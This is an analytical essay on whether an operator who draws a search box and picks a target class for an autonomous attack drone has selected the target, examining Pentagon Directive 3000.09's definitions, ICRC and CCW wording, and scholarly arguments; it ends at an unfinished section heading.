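# Does drawing a search box for a drone count as a human selecting the target?

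## What the operator sets and what the drone decides

Some attack drones carry a camera and a small computer that can look for a target without a pilot's help. Suppose a soldier draws a rectangle on a tablet map, sets a time limit, picks "armoured vehicle" from a menu and launches such a drone. Enemy jamming cuts the radio link on the way, but the drone reaches the rectangle and searches it. Its software detects something that looks enough like an armoured vehicle, and the drone dives into it and explodes. The soldier may learn only later which vehicle it hit, or may never learn. Did the soldier select that vehicle as the target, or did the drone?

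The rectangle and the time limit together form a search box, the area and period within which the drone may look for targets and strike them. Whether drawing one counts as selecting a target matters because governments and lawyers use the word "select" to define autonomous weapons. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the American military, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once someone has activated it, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. To engage a target is to use force on it. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes and interprets the law of armed conflict, uses nearly the same words in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026).

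The Pentagon's directive also defines selection, but states have not agreed on a definition. The international lawyer Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the word could cover both the operator's choice of a category and the machine's discovery of one member of it, or only the discovery.

### The steps of a strike

NATO's procedure for targets that appear at short notice is to find, fix, track, target and engage, then carry out two follow-up steps. For one small drone, five simpler steps are enough: find a possible target, identify it, choose to attack it, approach it and hit it.

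On an ordinary first-person-view (FPV) drone, the pilot does all of this by hand, watching live video from the drone's camera. With terminal homing, the drone flies the last stretch itself. Kollen Post reports in the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* that pilots at the front click on an object on the screen, such as a soldier, a bunker or an air-defence launcher, while the video link still works, and the drone keeps flying at that object after jamming breaks the link. Simple trackers follow a patch of pixels and can lose it when a vehicle drives through shadow or behind trees. Newer software recognises the object and keeps tracking it. In both cases, a person has already looked at the object and chosen it.

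In area search, nobody has looked at the object the drone attacks. Sari's example is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that flies to a preset area and circles there, searching for radar emissions. It compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars and dives on a match. If the radar switches off before impact, the Harpy aborts the attack. A crew can launch it without knowing whether the area contains any radar. The camera drone in the opening example searches the same way, but recognises targets by their appearance instead of their radio signals.

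| Step | Remote piloting | Terminal homing | Area search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find | Pilot, on live video | Pilot, on live video | Software, inside the box |
| Identify | Pilot | Pilot | Software, by comparison with a stored description |
| Choose | Pilot | Pilot, by marking one object | Disputed: the operator chose the class, the software settles on the object |
| Approach | Pilot | Software | Software |
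| Hit | Pilot | Software | Software |

Terminal homing, which locks on to a target that someone has already defined, changes only the last two rows. The ICRC therefore does not consider a weapon autonomous just because it has terminal homing.

Area search also moves the decisions in the upper rows to the drone, and it combines them. In the systems Sari describes, the software treats a positive match as approval to attack. A pilot who has identified a tank can still decide to leave it alone, perhaps because a better target is near or because something about the scene looks wrong. The drone doesn't stop to make that decision unless a programmer has written in a step for it. Disagreements about the search box are mostly about what belongs in the "choose" row.

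Whether the operator or the weapon selects the target can depend on settings as well as hardware. Sari also discusses the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb with automatic target recognition. In standard use, the aircrew picks a target type and assigns a particular target to each bomb. The manufacturer, Rafael, says that the user's policy and rules of engagement determine whether a bomb that cannot find its assigned target may attack another one, and has mentioned automatic selection of a secondary target as a possible upgrade. With that upgrade, a change of settings could move the same bomb from the middle column of the table to the right-hand one.

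### What the operator can fix before launch

An operator who will not see the target can still settle a good deal in advance:

- The boundary. The flight computer checks the drone's position against the lines on the map. Where jammers have also knocked out satellite navigation, the drone can estimate its position by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images, a method that Ukraine's defence ministry describes in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026). The boundary is then only as sharp as that estimate.
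- The time window, after which the drone has to stop searching.
- The target profile, which is the stored description that the software compares with what the sensors detect, and the level of certainty a match must reach before the drone attacks.
- The number of strikes. A drone that blows itself up can strike once, so the number is simply how many drones the operator sends into the box. If several vehicles match, a ranking set beforehand can determine which one the drone attacks.
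- Recall. A person can call the drone back only over a working link. Without one, the operator has to rely on automatic stops, such as a timer that makes the drone land or destroy itself.

The Pentagon's directive requires weapons to complete engagements within a timeframe and area that match the operator's intentions. If they can't, they must break off or get further input from the operator. A drone under heavy jamming cannot get that input, so any limit that matters has to be programmed in before take-off.

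None of these settings specifies a particular vehicle. In *Target profiles* (2020), a discussion paper for Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises new weapons, Richard Moyes distinguishes the two cases by what the commander specifies. A gunner applies force to a "where and when". The gunner may be wrong about what is there, but a person has chosen the place and moment. A weapon that searches applies force to a "what", and the exact place and moment depend on what its sensors detect within the set limits.

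### How a target profile works

A target profile is a set of conditions for sensor readings. The weapon applies force when the readings meet those conditions and its other settings allow it. Landmines have some of the crudest profiles in use. Moyes gives a pressure of more than 10 kg as a common trigger for an anti-personnel mine and more than 150 kg for an anti-vehicle mine. The 10 kg threshold is a proxy for a person, but a sheep can also exceed it.

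A camera drone uses a more elaborate stand-in. Developers train a neural network on labelled pictures of vehicles. In flight, the network scores how well each shape in the camera image fits the target class, and the drone attacks if the score passes a threshold. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, demonstrated the scoring step for Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. His software put a percentage above each Russian combat vehicle in a set of images. Vehicles in the background got lower figures, and some near the front reached 90%. A drone with a threshold of 85%, for example, would not attack the distant vehicles until it flew close enough for their scores to pass 85%.

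The score measures how closely the vehicle resembles those in the training pictures. It does not measure the probability that the vehicle is a lawful target, or show whether the crew is trying to surrender. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher quoted by the Kyiv Independent, said that the models on Ukrainian drones could tell a tank from a human being, but that nobody had worked out how to tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian.

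So the profile may not match what the operator intends to hit. Moyes imagines a commander who wants to hit enemy armour with a weapon whose profile is the engine heat of vehicles in general. That might do no harm on an empty training range, but on a road with civilian traffic, every car fits the profile. Developers can tighten the profile, but then it misses more real targets. A Ukrainian officer told Euromaidan Press that in trials at the front, the software often overlooked targets that a sharp-eyed pilot would have caught. The operator usually has to accept the balance the developers chose. Someone who taps "armoured vehicle" on a menu is relying on an engineer's earlier decisions about which pictures belonged in that class.

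### Why jamming makes onboard search attractive

Terminal homing needs a working video link until the pilot sees and marks the target. If jamming cuts the video several kilometres before that point, the pilot cannot mark anything. A drone that searches with its own computer does not need the link. Steering the drone through a fibre-optic cable also avoids the jamming but has its own trade-offs. Ukraine's shortage of soldiers is another reason to let drones search for themselves, since one operator could in principle run strikes on several targets at once.

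The best-known figures on the benefit come from *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study based on dozens of interviews by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It found that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that reached their targets from about 10–20% to about 70–80%, so a strike often took one or two drones instead of eight or nine. Humans were still making the engagement decisions when CSIS collected these figures, which are therefore good evidence for letting the drone fly the approach but little evidence of how well it would do if it also had to find the target.

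Area search in combat is less well documented. SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) relays a Ukrainian developer's description of one test, in which ten drones flew to a designated area and then switched to attacking on their own. Kyiv has not confirmed this account, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

### One box, three cases

An operator might set a search box of 2 km by 3 km, open for 30 minutes, with the target class "armoured vehicle". The operator might launch a drone into it in any of three situations.

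(a) The seen target: the operator sees one tank in the box on live video and marks it.

(b) The reported target: a scout reported a tank in the box 20 minutes ago. The operator has no picture of it now.

(c) The unknown target: the operator knows of no vehicle in the box and launches in case one is there or turns up.

In terminal homing, the operator sees the target and marks it, and the drone follows that object. The search box is at most a safeguard in case something goes wrong.

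The reported and unknown cases differ only in what the operator knew. The drone's settings are identical, including the match threshold, so it will fly the same search and attack the same things. An engineer who captured the drone and read its memory could not tell which launch it came from.

That knowledge is also soon out of date. A tank moving at 20 km/h travels the length of the box in nine minutes. Twenty minutes after the report, it could be almost 7 km away, and a different tank could have driven in. In the half hour the box is open, a vehicle at that speed can cover 10 km, so the drone might strike one that was far outside the box at launch. The profile describes armoured vehicles in general, so the software cannot single out the reported tank. If the drone destroys a tank in the reported-target case, the operator may well believe it was the one the scout saw, and may be wrong.

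### What depends on the answer

Under the Pentagon's directive, most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only what an operator has selected, do not need that review. If drawing the box counts as selecting the target, a drone built for area search could skip it. The meaning of "select" also matters in Geneva, where states are negotiating under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Their draft covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention.

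The law of armed conflict requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. If the operator selected the vehicle by drawing the box, that check should happen before launch, but if the drone selected it twenty minutes later, it is much less clear how anyone verified that particular vehicle. The ICRC insists that people are accountable for a bad strike either way, because a person always decides to launch.

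It also affects what a government can honestly tell the public. The statement "a human chose the target" is plainly true of the seen tank, but it is true of the unknown one only if choosing a class of object and an area of ground counts as choosing the target.

There are three main views. The first is that the operator selects the targets by setting the search box and the target class, and the drone carries out that choice. The second, held by the ICRC, is that the machine selects the target within limits a person sets, because the user neither chooses the specific target nor is likely to know what it will be. The third is that the right test is what the person knew, foresaw and could still control, not who selected the target.

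## How the Pentagon's directive defines selecting a target

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. A former Pentagon official whose office later rewrote the directive described it in War on the Rocks as the world's first policy on autonomous weapons. The rewritten version took effect in January 2023. Its glossary defines target selection and gives examples of what counts as a selected group, which answers much of the search-box question, at least for the American military.

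A third version of the directive should exist by now. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the Secretary of War to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. (The Defense Department has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026).) No updated text had appeared publicly by early December. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports the deadlines that the Pentagon set on 30 November for a new drone command and does not mention a new directive, but this is weak evidence that none exists. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued a text without publishing it. Until one appears, the 2023 definitions are the latest available.

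They differ from the 2012 ones on several points that bear on a search box.

| Point | 2012 version | 2023 version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target selection | A "determination" to engage a target or specific group | The "identification" of a target or specific group for engagement |
| Specific target group | Glossary leaves the term undefined | Glossary defines it and excludes classes and types |
| Limits on every engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
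| Lost communications | Explicit design rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms | No such rule |
| Waiver of the senior review | Cannot cover the legal review | Has no such exception |

### Capability and intention

The US Department of Defense's 2023 glossary defines an autonomous weapon system by its capability: it can select and engage targets without further intervention. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system depends instead on intention, covering systems intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The same drone can therefore meet both definitions. For example, a drone with search software can find and strike a vehicle by itself, but a unit may still intend to use it only on vehicles that a pilot has marked.

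The directive deals with this overlap by basing the review requirement on a weapon's modes of operation. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from the senior review only if none of its modes is intended to work as an autonomous weapon, so a weapon with both kinds of mode needs the review. Commanders must also use a weapon in line with its approval, and must get specific approval before using it outside the exempt uses. An army could not buy a drone as a homing drone and then switch on its search function at the front without further approval.

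Noah Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in Just Security in July 2026, discusses two drones made by the American company Anduril. The Altius 600 and 700 can recognise and track targets and coordinate with one another. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", someone who supervises and can step in, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final decision on each target. Tan concludes that a drone which could be an autonomous weapon is reportedly operated as a semi-autonomous one. That is a fair reading of the definitions, but it makes the label depend on a procedure that a unit can change overnight without any visible change to the drone.

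Under the directive's glossary, a semi-autonomous weapon may acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to an operator, prioritise selected targets, time the shot and home in, as long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select targets. This definition fully covers the case in which the operator sees the target.

### From "determination" to "identification"

The 2012 version of the directive defined target selection as the determination that a target is to be engaged. The 2023 version defines it as the "identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". A determination sounds like a decision, and an operator can decide about things that are out of sight. Under the 2012 wording, someone could have argued that the operator selected the target by determining, before launch, that any armoured vehicle in the search box was to be engaged,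 and that the drone only found one.

That argument is harder to make with "identification". In the unknown-target case, nobody has identified the vehicle the drone will hit until the software matches it to the profile. If selecting a target means identifying it for engagement, the software seems to be doing the selecting.

It would be a mistake to read too much into one noun, though. The Pentagon's text includes no reason for the change, and Human Rights Watch (2023) judged that the new directive revised the old policy without radically changing it. In both versions, what is selected must be an individual target or a specific group of targets, so even in 2012 an operator could not have selected "armoured vehicles" just by deciding to attack them. And since a semi-autonomous weapon may identify *potential* targets, selecting a target must mean identifying it "for engagement", not just identifying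 it.

Whether recognising a target also selects it depends on what happens after a match. If the software outlines a tank on a screen and waits for a pilot to approve the strike, the pilot selects the tank, even though the software found and classified it. If the drone dives as soon as it finds a match, recognising the tank also identifies it for engagement. The area-search systems in the previous section work this way.

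The Pentagon's directive treats selecting a target as something a machine can do, which conflicts with the view that only people can select and software just executes. Its opening paragraphs extend the rules to guided munitions "capable of automated target selection", and the 2012 version covered munitions that can "independently select and discriminate targets".

### A group, or a class with an address

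The glossary in the 2023 version defines a "specific target group" as a discrete group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla. A general class of targets does not qualify, and neither does a specific type, even a particular model of tank. The 2012 version used the phrase several times without explaining it, so a contractor could have argued that T-72 tanks were a specific target group because the T-72 is a specific type and there are many of them.

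This is the most important sentence in the directive for the search box, because the operator's menu offers classes and types of target. Choosing "armoured vehicle" or even "T-72" therefore does not select a target in the Pentagon's sense. Better recognition software would not change this, because a network that could tell every tank model apart without error would still be searching for a type.

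But the operator has also drawn a box, which leaves open whether "the armoured vehicles inside this box in the next 30 minutes" are a discrete group or a class of targets limited to one area.

The vehicles inside a search box are arguably a group. The box has sharp edges, and at any moment it contains a definite number of vehicles. The directive's glossary refers to a group of *potential* targets and does not require the operator to have seen or counted them. If a radio intercept revealed a flotilla leaving port, it would presumably be a particular flotilla even before anyone had a picture of it.

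The examples, however, suggest that drawing a search box does not select a group of targets. The aircraft in a flight are a group independently of the weapon. They take off together and fly under one leader, and they would be the same flight 10 km further north. The vehicles in a search box may share nothing except being in it, so the "group" changes if the operator moves the box by 500 metres. It also changes as vehicles drive in and out during the half hour. The box may even be empty, in which case the operator has taken the same steps without selecting anything.

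Paragraph 1.2.a(1)(b) of the directive provides a stronger argument that adding an area and a time limit to a class of target does not make it a specific target group. The paragraph's rule on limits of time and area applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Any autonomous weapon that obeyed it would have an area and a time limit, and would be looking for some class of thing. If that were enough to make a specific target group, the operator would have selected the targets, and the weapon would count as semi-autonomous. Hardly any weapons would be left in the autonomous category, and the sentence excluding classes would have almost no effect.

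A reading with that result is probably wrong. It makes more sense to treat the limits of time and area as constraints every weapon needs on an engagement, and selecting a target as a further step that only some operators take.

This shows that a box is not enough by itself, but it can still help. Suppose a scout watches three tanks park in a walled yard, and the operator draws the box tightly around the yard and launches two minutes later. "The armoured vehicles in the yard" then refers to those three particular tanks, because somebody knows which vehicles are there and they are unlikely to have changed in two minutes.

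Tan thinks the repeated word "particular" suggests that "any armored vehicle" is too broad, but complains that the Pentagon has never explained how tightly bound a group must be. This leaves it unclear how closely a real launch must resemble the walled-yard example. In the unknown-target case, this hardly matters, since the operator has no specific target in mind and is only choosing a class of target within a 2 km by 3 km box. The reported-target case is more awkward because the operator has a particular tank in mind, but the drone's settings don't identify it.

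### Munitions that lock on after launch

Some munitions acquire their target only after someone has fired them, using a sensor in the nose called a seeker. Once switched on, the seeker can detect something and lock on within an area called the acquisition basket. The munition may be unable to tell the intended target from a similar one next to it. Under the glossary in the US Department of Defense's directive, it still counts as semi-autonomous if crews rely on tactics and procedures that "maximize the probability" that the basket contains only targets an operator has selected.

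An operator must first select a target. The crew then aims and times the launch so that this target is probably the only one in front of the seeker when it turns on, and the seeker locks on to what it finds. Whether the munition is semi-autonomous therefore depends partly on what the crew does. The directive does not state how likely it must be that the selected target is the only one in front of the seeker.

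This clause is unnecessary for the seen-target launch, because the drone has already locked on to the marked tank, and it does not apply to the unknown-target launch, because the operator has not selected a target. A careful crew might establish that only enemy vehicles are likely to be in the box. That would be a valuable precaution, but the assurance in the glossary is about targets that an operator has already selected.

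The clause could apply when a scout has reported a tank, because the operator has selected that tank, or can at least claim to have. This leaves the question of what procedures make it likely that the drone will encounter only that tank.

The clause's test applies at the moment "when the seeker activates", which suits a missile that switches on its seeker near the end of its flight and looks at one patch of sea or ground. A searching drone keeps its camera running. If the camera could recognise a vehicle within a patch 300 metres square, the drone could spend half an hour looking through the 67 or so patches in the 6 km² box. To have the same assurance, the crew would need reason to think that the reported tank was the only matching vehicle anywhere the drone might search during that half hour. A 20-minute-old report does not give them that reason, though a second drone watching the roads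 might.

A launch against a reported target, as described in the example, probably does not satisfy the clause. It could satisfy the clause if the target were a lone tank in open country, someone kept watching it, and the operator shrank the search box around it.

The glossary also defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. Suppose the drone destroys a different enemy tank from the one in the scout's report. If the operator intended to hit only the reported tank, this was an unintended engagement, which the directive exists to prevent. If the operator answers that any enemy tank was an acceptable target, then the strike was intended, but the operator intended to hit a member of a class and can no longer claim to have selected an individual target.

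### The formation that scatters

Tan offers a case in which the operator initially has a stronger claim to have selected the target. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. At launch, this matches the glossary's example of a specific target group almost word for word. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have split up to find cover. The question is whether the drones may now search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

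Tan calls this uncertain, even if the drones stay inside the area the brigade assigned to them. He thinks such a search would arguably break the chain of human judgment that began with the choice of the formation. If the drones' attack then violated the law of war, it would be unclear whether the commander who approved the original target was responsible.

Whether the tanks still count as selected after they scatter depends largely on what the commander selected. If it was a set of ten tanks, they are still the same ten tanks, and the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon requires only that an operator has selected them, not that they stay together. If it was a formation, meaning tanks that move together, it stopped existing when they scattered. The word "discrete" in the glossary may favour this second reading, since a group that has dispersed among other vehicles is no longer separate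 from them. I am not confident in either reading from the text alone.

The swarm has a practical problem under either reading. While the tanks drive together, the drones do not need to recognise any particular one, because every tank in the cluster belongs to the target. Once the tanks scatter, the drones have to distinguish a tank from that formation from another unit's tank hiding in the same wood, and a target profile for tanks cannot do that. The drones would be searching an area for a class of object, which makes the launch very similar to the unknown-target case, however carefully the commander chose the target at the start.

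The directive seems to answer this more fully than Tan allows. If the commander meant to strike a formation and the formation has dissolved, paragraph 1.2.a(1)(b) suggests that the drones should call back for instructions, or abort if jamming prevents that. The commander could try to get around this by ordering a strike on "that formation, or any tank in the area". But the second half of that order names a class of targets, so carrying it out would require a weapon approved to operate autonomously.

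The commander's original selection could still stand if a scout drone keeps each of the ten tanks in view and passes on their positions, because the swarm can then fly to the tanks that the commander chose. The same applies to a single reported tank.

### When the link fails

The 2012 version of the US Department of Defense directive had a rule for a case very close to the jammed drone. It required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to make sure that, if communications degraded or failed, the weapon would not select and engage targets that an authorised human operator had not previously selected. An engineer could test this by cutting the link and watching whether the drone picked a new target.

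The 2023 version appears to have no equivalent rule. Its drafters may have thought the rule redundant, since a drone that starts choosing targets when it loses contact has an autonomous mode and so needs the senior review. The general duty to break off or obtain further input also remains, and the glossary lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. But the 2023 version leaves more to judgment than the old rule did, because its glossary says that minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives, not getting the risk as low as possible by never engaging.

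The old rule would not have settled whether drawing a search box counts as selecting a target, because it too depended on what an operator had "previously selected". Someone who believed that drawing the box selected the vehicles inside it could have believed that a drone searching the box after jamming obeyed the rule. The rule did establish that losing the link gave a semi-autonomous weapon no new freedom to choose targets.

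### What the label changes

Most autonomous weapons need two senior reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

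Before development, these officials verify, among other things, that the weapon's target selection logic and planned use account for risks to non-targets. Before fielding, they verify that the weapon has been tested under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. For a search-box drone, this would involve senior officials in matters otherwise left to developers, such as how the software performs when the enemy hides or disguises its vehicles.

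A semi-autonomous drone is exempt only from the directive's senior approvals. It still needs testing, trained operators and a legal review. Like an autonomous drone, it must also allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

A weapon needs a new review if developers change its algorithms, intended targets or operating environment so much that it falls outside what officials approved. That could matter for drones whose software learns new target classes every few months.

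The military departments submit weapons that require approval, and a Pentagon working group advises them on doubtful cases when they ask. So the service that wants a drone is apparently the first to interpret "specific target group" and decide whether the drone needs the review. Acquisition rules must require a written record of any finding that a weapon is exempt.

Apart from semi-autonomous weapons, the US Department of Defense exempts three kinds of use from the senior review:

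- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks. They may select only materiel targets, which means equipment and not people.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again against materiel targets. The 2012 version did not have this exemption.
- Weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel targets, such as some forms of electronic attack.

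A drone that hunts tanks behind enemy lines fits none of these, because it is attacking, it uses explosives, and no operator can supervise it once jamming has cut the link.

The directive does not apply to mines, even though an anti-vehicle mine strikes whatever matches its crude profile. It also excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as wire-guided munitions, so it may not cover an attack drone that a pilot steers through a fibre-optic cable.

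In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The directive's 2012 version did not allow a waiver of the legal review within that process. The 2023 version drops that exception, but the military departments still have a separate duty to conduct legal reviews. U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a legislative provision, requires notification of such waivers.

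The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, though the former official in War on the Rocks recalls that many people inside the Pentagon wrongly believed the 2012 version did. Tan thinks the natural reading is that the US military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, though he notes that the Pentagon has not said so directly. The text supports only the narrower claim that such a weapon needs approval or a waiver, either of which the Pentagon may grant. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate panel has also approved its own rules.

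There is no public record of officials ruling on a search box, and very little information about how they have classified real weapons. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The Pentagon was still saying little about how it applied the directive to specific weapons when DefenseScoop published *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* in June 2026.

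### What the update could settle

NSPM-11 does not define target selection or autonomous weapons, but it requires the new directive to be consistent with the White House's wider policy on military AI. That policy aims to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, which could favour a looser reading of "selected". But it also aims for AI systems to be controllable, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Nobody can monitor or correct a drone that is searching after its communications link has broken. To treat such a drone as controllable, the Pentagon would have to argue that limits programmed before launch provide enough control, or that so short a flight needs no correction.

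US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Pentagon in June to ask how the updated directive would prevent autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from hitting American troops. He also doubted that 90 days was enough time for adequate analysis. His question applies to the search box because a target profile for "armoured vehicle" also fits friendly vehicles, whereas an operator who marks one tank on live video has at least a chance to notice whose it is.

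In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the Pentagon should extend its definition of an autonomous weapon system to software that selects targets and directs other weapons. They argue that people still apply the definition mainly to the drone or munition, while other software increasingly assigns the targets. If a planning program picks out a tank and sends its position to a drone, which flies there and hits it, the drone on its own resembles a simple homing weapon. But for a weapon to count as semi-autonomous, the 2023 glossary requires an *operator* to have selected the target, and it defines an operator as a person. If nobody reviewed the program's choice, the drone does not meet that definition, even though it never searched for anything.

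Tan makes the more modest request that the Pentagon define "specific target group" and deal with the edge cases. For search boxes, a useful definition would have to state whether the group must exist at launch, whether vehicles can join it afterwards, and how old the operator's information about it may be.

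## The case that drawing the box is selecting the target

On this argument, a soldier who fixes the place, the time and the kind of target has chosen what the drone will hit, and the drone only carries out the choice. Similarly, a diner who orders the soup of the day has chosen a dish without knowing which soup it is. Under the Pentagon's glossary, an operator who picks a class or type of target has not selected a specific target group, but the glossary binds only the American military, and its drafters gave "select" a narrower meaning than it has in everyday use.

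### Deciding without seeing

The argument is most convincing when the person launching the drone knows a lot about the search area. Suppose radio intercepts and a reconnaissance flight show that an enemy armoured company is moving up a valley. The civilians left months ago, and the nearest friendly vehicle is 15 km away. An operator draws the search box across the valley, limits the search to half an hour, picks "armoured vehicle" and launches. The drone cannot widen the box, stay longer or add lorries to its list. Anything it hits will have met conditions that the operator set for good reasons. The operator has deliberately left open only which of several equally good targets the drone will meet first, because that makes no difference to the plan.

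Pilots fire at aircraft beyond visual range without seeing them, so it would be odd to object that the drone's operator never saw the vehicle. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) describes such an engagement. A computer finds the other aircraft, usually by radar, and the pilot has no image of it, only data such as its speed, altitude and response to an identification signal. Scharre and Horowitz still hold that the pilot decides which aircraft to attack.

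Soldiers also do not normally need to supervise a weapon all the way to its target. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, a March 2026 interview, describes a pilot who believes there is an enemy radar ahead and fires a missile that finds it with its own seeker. Nobody controls the missile after launch, even though the radar might be on the roof of a school. The speaker calls this the status quo and classes the missile as semi-autonomous.

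Unlike a pilot, a drone also has no discretion to spare a vehicle that matches its target profile, so if anybody chose the target, it seems a person did so before launch. The British government took a similar position at the Geneva talks in 2018. According to Sari, it suggested that the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships, can detect targets using parameters its controller has set but cannot select them by its own reasoning.

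Selecting doesn't require discretion, so this point is weaker than it looks. A coin-sorting machine has no discretion, but once a bank has decided that it wants pound coins, the machine picks out each one. Scharre and Horowitz likewise write that some weapons select their own targets, though they avoid the word "decision" for anything a weapon does because it would raise questions about machine intelligence and free will.

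### Targeting as staff work

Military lawyers and scholars add that by the time anyone launches a weapon, a whole organisation may have spent days narrowing down the targets. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), Ekelhof argues that the study of human control over weapons should start with how armed forces actually carry out targeting. In her ICRC blog post *Autonomous weapons* (2018), she doubts that "meaningful human control", a phrase diplomats often use, is the only or the best way to describe the human role.

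NATO's procedure for planned attacks, which Sari describes, shows how much people can settle in advance. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body, decides which sets of targets planners may consider. Analysts look for targets within those sets and judge how much each contributes to the enemy's operations. Staff officers check the intelligence on each target and whether attacking it would be lawful, and estimate the harm to civilians, before the target goes on a prioritised list. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, concludes that in many situations a state could lawfully use weapons that perform targeting tasks without direct human input, if it followed similar steps and people still decided when and how to use the weapon.

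However, this process produces a list of particular targets, such as one command post or one bridge. Before attacking, the crew must also positively identify the target, which means establishing that the object in front of them is the one on the list. With a search box, the staff may specify only a category, which the software then narrows down to one vehicle. The people upstream have done most of the narrowing, perhaps nearly all of it, but not the last step. The reported tank differs from the unknown one in whether a person took that step.

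Sari therefore treats selection as work that people and machines can share. This is probably the fairest description of what happens, but it only partly supports the claim that drawing the box is selecting the target. If selection is shared, the operator who draws the box has started selecting a target but has not finished.

### What supporters of these weapons claim

The governments and officials who defend such weapons usually claim less than that the operator has selected the target. The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), a working paper for the CCW talks, distinguishes three ways to use autonomy:

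- A missile recognises an air-defence launcher that the operator has already picked out, and steers itself there.
- Sensors help an operator decide what to attack, as when a radar traces incoming shells back to the gun that fired them.
- A weapon selects and engages specific targets that the commander "did not know of" when activating it.

A launch against an unknown target belongs under the last heading, where the American paper says the weapon selects the target. The paper still defends the launch, on the grounds that a commander can intend to attack potential military objectives, weigh the risk to civilians, and take precautions such as warnings and self-destruct mechanisms. It compares this with laying anti-tank mines in a mountain pass, which soldiers may lawfully do without a specific tank in mind.

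The American government repeated the three uses in its *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020). An earlier American paper, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), describes the Pentagon's policy as a deliberate choice to permit weapons programmed to make targeting "decisions". It also lists selecting targets among the tasks that armed forces have already automated sensibly.

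Robert Work, the US deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, comes closer to the argument in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). He proposes that once a person has started a sequence meant to end in lethal force, the weapon may complete it without further oversight, within authorised limits of space and time. He considers human judgment sufficient as long as the weapon's selection of a target follows directly from a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack.

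Even so, Work attributes the selection to the weapon. He classes weapons that search a "kill box" for imprecisely located targets as autonomous. In his account, a person chooses a semi-autonomous weapon's target before activating it, while an autonomous weapon selects its target after a person activates it.

More recent writers also focus on the circumstances of use. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College Press, offers the Pentagon a framework for working out when, where and how to employ autonomous weapons. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that the legal duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians governs how people use weapons more than which weapons they own. On both accounts the box matters a great deal, since it is one of the commander's main means of controlling the weapon. But a commander can control a weapon by setting its limits without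 selecting what it hits.

The CCW draft contains the wording that most helps the argument. Sari quotes a sentence that entered the text in March 2026 and reached its present form in June. It excludes a weapon from the definition when the people planning or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". An operator could claim that drawing a box determines a group, and unlike the Pentagon's glossary, the sentence does not expressly rule out classes of targets. But "specific" probably applies to the group as well as to the single target. And hardly any weapons would still count as autonomous if any box were enough, as with the Pentagon's definitions.

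### Artillery and homing torpedoes

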